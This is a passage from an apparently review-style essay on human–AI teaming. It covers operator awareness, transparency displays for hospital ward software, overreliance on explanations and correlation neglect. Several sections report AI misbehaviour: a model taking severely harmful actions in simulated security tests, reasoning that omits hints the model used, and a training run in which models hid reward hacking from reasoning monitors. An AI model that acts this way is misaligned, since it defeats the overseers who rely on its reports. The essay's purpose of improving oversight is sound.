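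Anthropic was investigating its own products and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results, so its comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. It has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access for a separate investigation. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. The newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the setting was simulated.

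### Tool or teammate

Many researchers in this area want to build a machine that deserves to be called a teammate. Gervits and colleagues use the word in their title, and Poelitz and colleagues want AI to become "a genuine collaborative partner". Thinking of a machine as a teammate leads designers to consider things that people seldom ask of a tool, such as keeping track of obligations or asking when an instruction is unclear. It may also affect how users behave. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to clear up a misunderstanding when they believed they were talking to an AI rather than a person. If operators treat a system as a mere tool, they may not correct its errors about them.

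But the security tests support Ben Shneiderman's warning that the word "teammate" makes people expect too much. Anthropic remarked in July that a human participant who had to go to the lengths Mythos 5 did would probably have realized that this was no longer an exercise. A supervisor who thinks of the system as a colleague will expect it to stop where a colleague would. The word can also obscure who is responsible for the result, because a machine cannot share the blame as human teammates do.

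A 2026 proposal separates three things that calling a system a teammate combines: function, experience and responsibility. Function is whether the system does what a teammate would do. An approver can test this by checking whether it asks when it is unsure, keeps to its permissions and remembers corrections. Experience is whether working with the system feels like teamwork, which is poor evidence of function. Even among the human pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, those whose Guide could watch the drawing reported closer understanding, but their routes were no more accurate. Responsibility stays with people however well the system performs. Anthropic accepted this when it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, although a partner had built the tests.

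The hospital can reasonably ask its supplier for ward software that behaves like a good colleague, keeping a record of who has seen what and sending a question when a reading looks odd. The nurses' training should still describe it as software, and the hospital should name the person responsible for the pages it sends on each shift.

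## Showing operators what the system is doing while it works

A nurse who is responsible for the pages sent by patient-ranking software during her shift needs to see what the software is doing. She can learn in training how it usually behaves, but not that it stopped using an oxygen sensor at 2 a.m. that day. When she ranked the patients herself, she would have noticed a bad reading as she worked.

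### What watching does to awareness

A nurse who ranks thirty patients by hand reads every chart, so she learns which patients have been getting worse. When software ranks them for her, she gets the order without that knowledge. If the software fails, she has to work out the state of the whole ward before she can take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task and an expert system that automated varying amounts of it. When the expert system failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to make their next decision than those who had worked by hand. They had perceived the information about as well but understood it less well. Understanding is the second of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed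 this mainly to the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it. People who kept some part in the decisions lost less situation awareness.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance but was associated with poorer awareness and poorer performance once the automation failed. The harm was most likely when machines moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Both forms of the ward software are at or past that point, because ranking the options is already most of the work of choosing one.

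Some researchers doubt that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Such crews have long training, firm procedures and many instruments, so the loss may depend a good deal on what people can still see and do while the automation runs.

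Driving studies give an idea of how long a takeover lasts. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the slowest driver's car would have travelled about 800 metres. A driver with hands on the wheel may still not understand the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people clips of traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road. Their placements stopped improving at clip lengths of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

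The National Academies report cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

### Three levels of transparency

Designers can restore some of what the operator loses by showing her more of the system's work. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a scheme for this in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The scheme applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the system. At level 1 the operator sees the system's current actions and goals. At level 2 she sees the reasons for them, including the constraints the system is working under. At level 3 she sees what the system predicts will happen and how uncertain those predictions are.

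The lines below are invented examples for the adaptive ward software. A change of input or method could fit under any of the levels, but a system that makes such changes on its own needs a separate line for them.

| What the operator sees | Sample line |
|---|---|
| Level 1: what it is doing | Bed 4 is now first. The doctor will be paged in 60 seconds unless you cancel. |
| Level 2: why | Breathing rate in bed 4 rose from 18 to 26 since 01:00. |
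| Level 3: what it expects, and how sure it is | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours: 70%. Of patients given 60–80% this year, two in three were transferred. |
| Change of input | Oxygen reading for bed 4 ignored since 02:00 because of a weak signal. Last value used: 91%. |
| Change of method | New model in use since 06:00. Nine patients changed rank with no change in their readings. |

Members of the Army group tested the levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles while a software agent proposed two plans for each mission and recommended one, though not always the better one. Participants made better choices as the display added the second and third levels. They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

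Showing operators more detail does not always help them. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people supervised a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. Those who saw the agent's reasons were less likely to accept its suggestions without scrutiny, but complacency returned when they were also shown information that was hard to interpret. An operator who can't tell how information affects her decision may go along with the recommendation.

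Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, offers similar sample lines, including one that flags an outlier and warns that the system overreacts to noise in that type of data. In Tong's account, explanation leads to mutual adaptation, which leads to shared mental models, but the experiments on explanations are much less encouraging.

### Explanations make advice more persuasive

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered reading-comprehension questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by humans rather than the AI also had this effect.

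The same thing happened with a much newer model. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. For each car, GPT-5.1 had given one verdict from the photographs, one from the specifications and an overall verdict from both. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Depending on their group, they also saw the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right for 75% of them. The table compares the groups that saw the least and the most information.

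| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised the total in the bottom row because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. A hospital that looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that the display helps people judge the advice. The AI was right in three quarters of the cases, so the 9.6-point gain on those cases added 7.2 points to the total, while the 8.4-point loss on wrong advice took away only 2.1. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, the fuller display would have made their decisions worse. Someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%, more than the average of any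 group.

Showing people the separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode, from 41.9% to 35.8%. With explanations, that share fell only slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%, while acceptance of right advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The pattern with explanations looks more useful, but Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on right and on wrong advice, so they do not conclude that explanations helped people distinguish right advice from wrong.

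When the AI reached the same verdict from the photographs and the specifications, showing people this agreement reduced how often they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Showing them a conflict between the two verdicts changed almost nothing. The researchers had made the AI equally accurate in both cases, and both verdicts came from the same model, so they could easily share its mistakes. In a real system, conflict may well be a sign that the advice is less reliable. Participants couldn't learn whether this was true in the experiment, because nobody told them which of their decisions were correct.

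Skill in the task gives people some protection against an AI's mistakes, though not much. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring with an AI's suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. People who had no suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

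### Stated confidence

A confidence figure seems more useful than an explanation because it varies from case to case and directly indicates how far to rely on the output. People respond to it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims to check with the help of a language model. For each claim, they could use the model's verdict or ask for more research. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the model's stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was below.

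In this experiment, though, Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that the model was right as often at low certainty as at high. People could not use the certainty to judge whether the advice was correct, but they still moved 16 points towards or away from the advice because of it, much as the car buyers did with agreement.

Participants still told good advice from bad fairly well, using 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, probably because they could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on. Nearly two thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, compared with only 10% to 28% in earlier studies, where people had to follow links to outside pages. But every group in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how much they helped.

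Seeing an explanation as well made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but fewer of those who saw one opened every document. Without a written explanation, 83% of participants did so, compared with 55% or 57% of those with one, depending on its type. Skipping documents can be sensible, because a good summary saves work, but it is risky if the summary is wrong. People who open the documents can still misjudge them. The researchers had left out where the documents came from, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

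Showing operators a system's confidence can help when the figures are informative. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) describes experiments by Tejeda and others in which people weighed the AI's stated confidence, their own confidence and the AI's general record, and came close to the best possible strategy. Other studies in the review found that people could adjust their reliance on the AI without being told the right answers, by judging it on questions where they were sure of their own answer.

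This method fails when the operator has no firm knowledge of her own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people consulted an AI adviser repeatedly. They adjusted their reliance to its quality only if they got explicit feedback on their answers. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Advisers were more persuasive when arguing for true claims than for false ones only in back-and-forth conversation with people who were already confident of the true answer.

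A display should therefore show a confidence figure only if someone has checked such figures against outcomes in the place where people will use them. This is why the sample line about intensive care includes the past record. If the software switches models, the record has to start again.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Even if explanations mostly persuade, some help people catch errors. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. On this account, an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. One that takes as long to check as the task itself does not help, because the reader still has to do all the work or take the answer on faith.

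In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions, the screen also highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall if the suggested exit was wrong.

In the first study, the highlighted path reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, where people could trace the route themselves with moderate effort. In the later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, such as a highlighted path rather than a list of directions like "left, up, right, up", and when a correct answer earned more money.

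Mazes are a favourable case because the wrong explanations always contained a mistake anyone could see, such as a line crossing a wall. The explanation of a car's price contained nothing so easy to check. A reader could judge whether the argument was plausible, but she could check it only against the listing she was already looking at. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest that their displays described how the system had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car.

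On a hospital ward, an alert is more useful if it points the nurse to something she can check in seconds. If it reads "Oxygen 84%, weak signal", she knows to check the sensor clip. A paragraph on how the model weighs oxygen against age and diagnosis would take longer to read than the patient's chart, and she couldn't tell whether it was right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also change when the advice appears. Cognitive forcing features make people think before they accept a suggestion. In the best-known version, the operator must give her own judgement before she sees the advice, and can revise that judgement afterwards. Other versions make her wait for the advice or ask for it.

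*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these three versions with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment where 199 people made decisions about the nutrients in meals. Forcing made people significantly less likely to accept wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that people also accepted less of the correct advice, so overall accuracy rose less than the fall in overreliance suggests. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also notes that forcing, despite its benefits, often reduces usability and satisfaction.

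Asking a nurse to name the three patients who worry her most before the system shows its ranking takes time, which she has least of when the ward is busiest. If she dislikes the step, she will find a way round it, perhaps by typing in any three bed numbers to make the list appear. A hospital could use the step sparingly, for instance only at the start of a shift. This would also make her look at the patients while she still has time, which may preserve some of the awareness she loses by watching a list.

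### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The highlighted path in the maze was the AI's actual path, because the researchers had drawn it that way. Operators of real systems often get a less dependable explanation, which a language model writes about its own decision. The explanation may describe how the model reached its answer, or it may be a plausible account that the model produced alongside the answer.

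Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by changing the input and watching whether the answer and the reasons change together. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions, and their stated reasons hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used hints hidden in the question instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the test is just as easy to run on a new one. If the ward software gives a fast breathing rate as the reason for a patient's rank, an engineer can set the rate to normal in a copy of the record and check that the patient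 moves down, as they should if the stated reason is real.

Training can widen the gap between the reasoning a model writes and the method it uses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly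 constant.

An operator who supervised this model by reading its reasoning would have seen far fewer shortcuts over time and concluded that the model was improving, when it was getting worse. The operator would have missed about one shortcut in nine at first and more than one in three later.

Written reasoning may also become misleading for reasons other than a penalty on the text. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) trained openly available models with a common technical penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described solving the problem properly. Written reasoning may also come to cover less of what a model does. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra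 model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps.

Such text is still useful to operators. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so a supervisor who acted on every mention would have caught many of them. But she can't conclude that nothing is wrong just because the text mentions no problem. Anthropic's automatic monitor made that error in the security tests.

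An operator who builds her mental model from the system's explanations may gradually learn a wrong one. After a few months of reading that patients ranked at the top because of their breathing rate, a nurse will expect a patient with a normal rate to rank low, and may stop looking at him. If the system actually relies on something else, such as how often staff have written notes about a patient, her prediction will fail in just the cases where she feels most sure of it. She will see no sign of the error on the screen, because the explanations will still sound right.

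She can rely more on records that ordinary software makes automatically. A log can show which readings went into the model, which were left out, which version ran and what happened next. These records are true whatever the model writes, though they can't show how it weighed the readings. For the support form of the ward software, the log is the whole explanation. Designers of the adaptive form should take as much of the "why" line as they can from the log, and label anything a language model has written. A buyer should also ask the supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its explanations.

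### Choices for the designer

No experiment settles the whole layout, but the evidence supports a rough division.

| When to show it | What to show |
|---|---|
| Always | What the system is doing now, what it will do next and when, and which inputs are missing or ignored |
| On request | Reasons, source documents, the separate results from each kind of data, earlier versions of the ranking, and what colleagues in other roles can see |
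| As an alert | An action that the operator has little time to stop, a change of input or method that alters a current decision, and a case unlike those the system was tested on |

The permanent part of the display has to be short. Steyvers and Kumar warn that too much information about the model can overload people and lead them to rely on it poorly. Missing inputs belong in the permanent part because the nurse can act on them. A status line must also look different when something is wrong, unlike the word "RETARD" on the displays of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.

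The system can wait to show its reasons until the operator asks, since an explanation beside every recommendation mostly makes the recommendation more convincing. The evidence should be one click away in the same window, as it was for the fact-checkers. The National Academies suggest filters that let team members show or hide each other's information, so that the nurse could check what the doctor's screen shows about bed 4 without having it in view all night.

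The system should alert the operator when a change would lead her to do something differently. When software that ranks patients switches to a different model, a log entry is enough if the order stays the same, but if nine patients move, she needs to know before she next uses the list. If she got an alert for every change, she would soon learn to dismiss them all.

Mishra and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a display that shows the separate results only when they conflict, along with a statement of what conflict means for reliability. This would avoid the false reassurance of visible agreement, at least at first. But an operator who knows the rule will learn that an empty space means agreement, and may be reassured by that instead. The designer would have to check past cases to see whether conflict predicts errors in this particular system, and then test the display on people who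 have had time to get used to it.

Some systems work too fast, or on too many cases, for anyone to follow each decision. The National Academies say nobody should expect people to step in before such a system makes an error, though they may be able to switch it off or change how it behaves. Messages about single cases are of little use to operators of these systems. They need to see how many inputs the system has dropped in the past hour, how often it has acted and how far both figures are from normal, with the stop control on the same screen.

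## Combining the system's judgement with one's own

However good the display is, the operator still has to combine the system's output with her own judgement. To do this, she needs to know how accurate the system is and how much of its evidence she has already used. Evidence overlap is the extent to which the person and the system base their judgements on the same information.

### Sixteen to one or four to one

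Suppose a doctor starts from even odds that a patient has a disease. Her reading of a scan favours disease 4 to 1, which puts the chance at 80%. A system reads the same scan and also arrives at 4 to 1. If the two readings were independent, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a 94% chance. But if both rest wholly on the same evidence, such as one shadow on the lung, the odds stay at 4 to 1. If half of the system's evidence is new to her and carries as much weight as the other half, the odds are 8 to 1, an 89% chance.

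The system is equally accurate in all three cases, so she can't tell from its accuracy which answer is right. The difference matters if she would start a risky treatment at 90% but not at 80%. Treating sources that share evidence as independent is a mistake that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect.

The gap is wider for rare diseases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy ones. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, while two independent flags mean an 83.1% chance. If the AI only repeats the doctor's evidence, the chance after two flags is still 6.5%.

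What a disagreement means also depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the system's. If the nurse and the ward software both assess the patient in bed 4 by his breathing rate and disagree, one of them has probably made a mistake, and she should count his breaths again. If she is worried because his skin is clammy, which the software doesn't record, a low rank is no reason to drop her worry.

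### When assistance helps and when it hurts

Amin and colleagues built a general model of the problem. A person has to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how severe a disease is, and her loss is the square of her error. The evidence consists of many small cues with independent errors. The person and the AI each have some of the cues, and they may share a few or many of them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
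|---|---|
| τ₀ | The precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher figure means less uncertainty |
| τH | The precision of the human's own evidence |
| τA | The precision of the AI's evidence |
| λ | Evidence overlap: the share of the AI's cues that the human already has, from 0 to 1 |
| T | τ₀ + τH + τA, the total precision if nothing overlapped |

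The expected losses are:

- **Human alone:** 1/(τ₀ + τH)
- **AI alone:** 1/(τ₀ + τA)
- **Assisted human who ignores the overlap:** 1/T + 2λτA/T²

In the last formula, 1/T is the loss she would have if the two sets of evidence were independent. The rest is the penalty for overlap, which disappears when λ is zero. Someone who allowed for the overlap correctly would never do worse with the AI than without it, because she would use only the part of its evidence that was new to her. In this model, assistance does harm only because of how people combine the evidence.

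The table gives the losses when τ₀ and τH are both 1 and the human already has 60% of the AI's cues.

| AI's precision (τA) | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted human | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | Human alone |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | Assisted human |
| 1.6 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.426 | AI alone |

Amin and colleagues call these three regions impairment, complementarity and automation. If λ is below one half, assistance always improves on the human alone. Above one half, it does so only if τA exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. The AI alone outperforms the assisted human once its precision exceeds about 1.2. As overlap grows, the region between these two limits shrinks, and it vanishes when λ reaches ½ + τH/(2(τ₀ + τH)), here 0.75. Beyond that point, either the human or the AI should decide alone.

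A stronger AI can make things worse for a person who double counts the cues she shares with it. With 90% overlap, raising the AI's precision from 0.1 to 0.5 raises her loss from 0.517 to 0.544, compared with 0.500 if she had no AI. A stronger AI uses more cues, but she already has nine in ten of them. She counts each of those twice, including any that mislead her, such as a fold of skin that looks like a shadow on the lung. She also gives the AI's answer more weight because she knows it is more precise. The one new cue in ten doesn't make up for the double counting.

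### Why too little trust can help

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a November follow-up by the same group, adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions and described the person with two parameters. Awareness runs from 0 for someone who ignores the overlap to 1 for someone who allows for it fully. The second parameter, which the paper calls trust, multiplies the weight she gives to the AI's evidence, and is 1 if she gives it full weight and less than 1 if she discounts it. This is closer to a measure of how much she relies on the system than of what she expects from it.

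Ignoring overlap and giving the system too little weight can offset each other. In the scan example, suppose the doctor ignores the overlap but gives the system's evidence only a quarter of its weight. She then multiplies her own odds of 4 to 1 by the fourth root of 4, which gives 5.7 to 1, or 85%. If the evidence overlaps completely, the right answer is 80%, so she is 5 points too high, instead of the 14 points too high she would be if she gave the system full weight. But if the two readings are independent, the right answer is 94%, and she has left out most of what the system could add.

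In the model, assistance can harm a person who ignores the overlap, λ, only if λ is above 1 minus half her trust. This threshold is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. With less trust, however, the AI alone overtakes the team at a lower capability, a measure of how informative its evidence is. At 50% overlap, this happens once the AI's capability reaches 1.41 times the human's at half trust and 1.62 times at full trust. The best level of trust therefore depends on the system and the task.

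*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, an MIT press release on WebWire, describes teams with high overlap and strong correlation neglect as doing worse than either member would alone. That can happen in the first model, where people estimate a quantity. In the follow-up's model of yes-or-no decisions, the assisted person does better than at least the weaker of the two unless the overlap is total. The harm can also be small. With 90% overlap and full trust, the follow-up's formula implies that a person who is right 76% of the time alone falls to 75% at worst.

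### What people did with real AI advice

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from cases where the AI had recommended a definite answer. Assistance raised accuracy from 61% to 82%.

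The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (the main estimate of trust was 0.285, and a second method gave 0.254). They still followed GPT-4o in 70% of the cases where they disagreed with it, because its evidence was often strong enough to prevail even at this reduced weight. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and would have added 2.6 points to the team's accuracy. With Llama, the same kind of rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question, while the workers could read the AI's actual answer and judge whether it made sense.

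The data are much less informative about double counting. One method put workers' awareness of the overlap at about 0.3 and the other at 1, which would mean that they allowed for it perfectly. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but little else. Their preferred estimates of overlap were low, 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double counting could not have done much harm. The other method gave 48% and 37%, which reverses the order of the two models. Overlap also varied by subject, from about 20% in mathematics to almost none in moral reasoning.

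Kong and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o alone would have scored 88%, more than the 85% that workers achieved with it. But Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the same dataset and found that people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, which they put at 71%. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how they measured GPT-4o's performance alone. Kong and colleagues scored the recommendations it made to workers and left out the cases where it made none. Riedl and Weidmann used its accuracy on the questions with no person involved. If a worker got a better answer by asking GPT-4o a better question, the first method attributes the improvement to GPT-4o and the second attributes it to the team. The second method is better for a hospital deciding whether to remove the person, because nobody would then be there to ask the better question.

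Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions. People whose messages showed more attention to what the AI knew benefited more from using it, though they were no better when working alone. This is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if an accurate mental model of the system helps.

### Radiologists who knew better than to ignore the AI

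Overlap is likely to be higher when an expert and a machine look at the same picture. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy by the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

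The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had something to add to the AI's predictions, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

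The average combines two opposite effects, since the AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and hurt when it was uncertain. To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues studied the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients both with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart. They estimated that these radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26, where 1 would be ideal for both. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

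Underweighting the AI cannot by itself explain the harm, because a person who moves her estimate in the right direction but not far enough still ends up nearer the right answer. Correlation neglect can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has seen a shadow on the X-ray puts the chance at 60%, while the AI puts it at 40%. The AI's 40% looks like support for the diagnosis because it is higher than the 10% she would expect for an average patient. But if the AI usually gives 70% for X-rays with a shadow like this one, 40% is a sign that the shadow is harmless, and she should lower her estimate. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, she would raise it to about 70%, and trusting the AI less would only make the increase smaller.

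It would help a radiologist to know what the AI usually predicts for patients who look to her like the current one. She can't learn this from a general accuracy figure. The radiologists' training had included the AI's performance figures, 50 worked examples and the fact that it used only the X-ray, but this was evidently not enough to teach them to combine its predictions with their own judgement well. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone.

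The experiment used the specialists' pooled opinion as its standard, which could be wrong, although the results held up under several other ways of setting the standard. The radiologists also varied, and 48% of them did improve with the AI.

### When teams beat their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

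Which of these figures matters depends on which options are available. If the law requires a doctor to make the decision, a hospital should compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't. If the hospital could let either the doctor or the AI decide alone, it should compare the team with whichever of the two does better alone.

Teams outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was the better member, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. The bird and hotel-review experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate both cases. People identified 81% of the birds correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to rely on their own judgement. The pattern also fits the Bayesian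 framework, in which a strong enough AI does better alone than with a person who misuses its advice. But it doesn't test the framework, because the review did not measure evidence overlap.

The type of task mattered too. Teams did worse than their better member by 0.27 when choosing between set options, and better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

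Most of the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the review had told participants the right answers as they went along. Teams tended to score 0.17 below their better member without this feedback and 0.12 above with it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with teams scoring 0.31 below their better member without feedback and 0.30 above with it. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the studies could explain these results. They still give reason to doubt that the average of −0.23 applies to experienced operators who learn the outcomes of their cases.

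### How far the older results apply to current systems

Most of the AI in the 2024 review was not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall gain or loss in its studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI alone, with 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This suggests that the shortfall remains, though the results from 2022 and 2023 might have been a sign that it was disappearing.

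AI agents did the searching, reading and extraction for the new review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure is less reliable than the first. Teams did better in experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI. This supports the earlier review's suggestion, but it is again only a correlation.

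The arithmetic of overlap applies to any system, however capable. The measured weights and rankings may not hold for current systems, because they were measured with GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8b and the radiologists' AI, a 2019 academic model called CheXpert, which are all much weaker. If the framework is right, findings that AI advice fails to help people are the least likely to last, since a strong enough AI helps even a person who double counts, unless she already has nearly all of its information. Findings that the team does worse than the AI alone are more likely to last and to extend to more tasks.

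Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap should stay about the same as AI improves, provided the AI draws on the same pool of information. An AI that gets better at reading X-rays detects more of what the radiologist sees and more of what she misses, in similar proportions. But new inputs can change the overlap. The radiologists' advantage over CheXpert was the clinical history, which it did not use. A system that also uses the history already accounts for much of what they had to add, so a radiologist who still treats her knowledge of the history as separate evidence will count it twice. The same applies to the nurse once the adaptive ward software begins to use the clinical notes. The table of inputs that a buyer requests from the supplier could therefore include another column showing which inputs the operator also uses.

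Results from one-way advice may understate what people can achieve when they can question the system. Riedl and Weidmann applied their method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people received fixed advice and could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. But in the ChatBench conversations, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself.

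But conversation also makes overlap harder to judge. One researcher told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that generative AI has no natural benchmark for how people should ideally update their judgements, against which to compare their actual decisions. A person can also create overlap by telling the system what she thinks. If a doctor types that she suspects pneumonia and asks for an opinion, the answer may rest partly on her suspicion, which would make the system's agreement weaker evidence than it seems. She can avoid this by describing the findings and leaving out her own conclusion until the system has given one.

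## Setting how far to rely on the system when not every input can be checked

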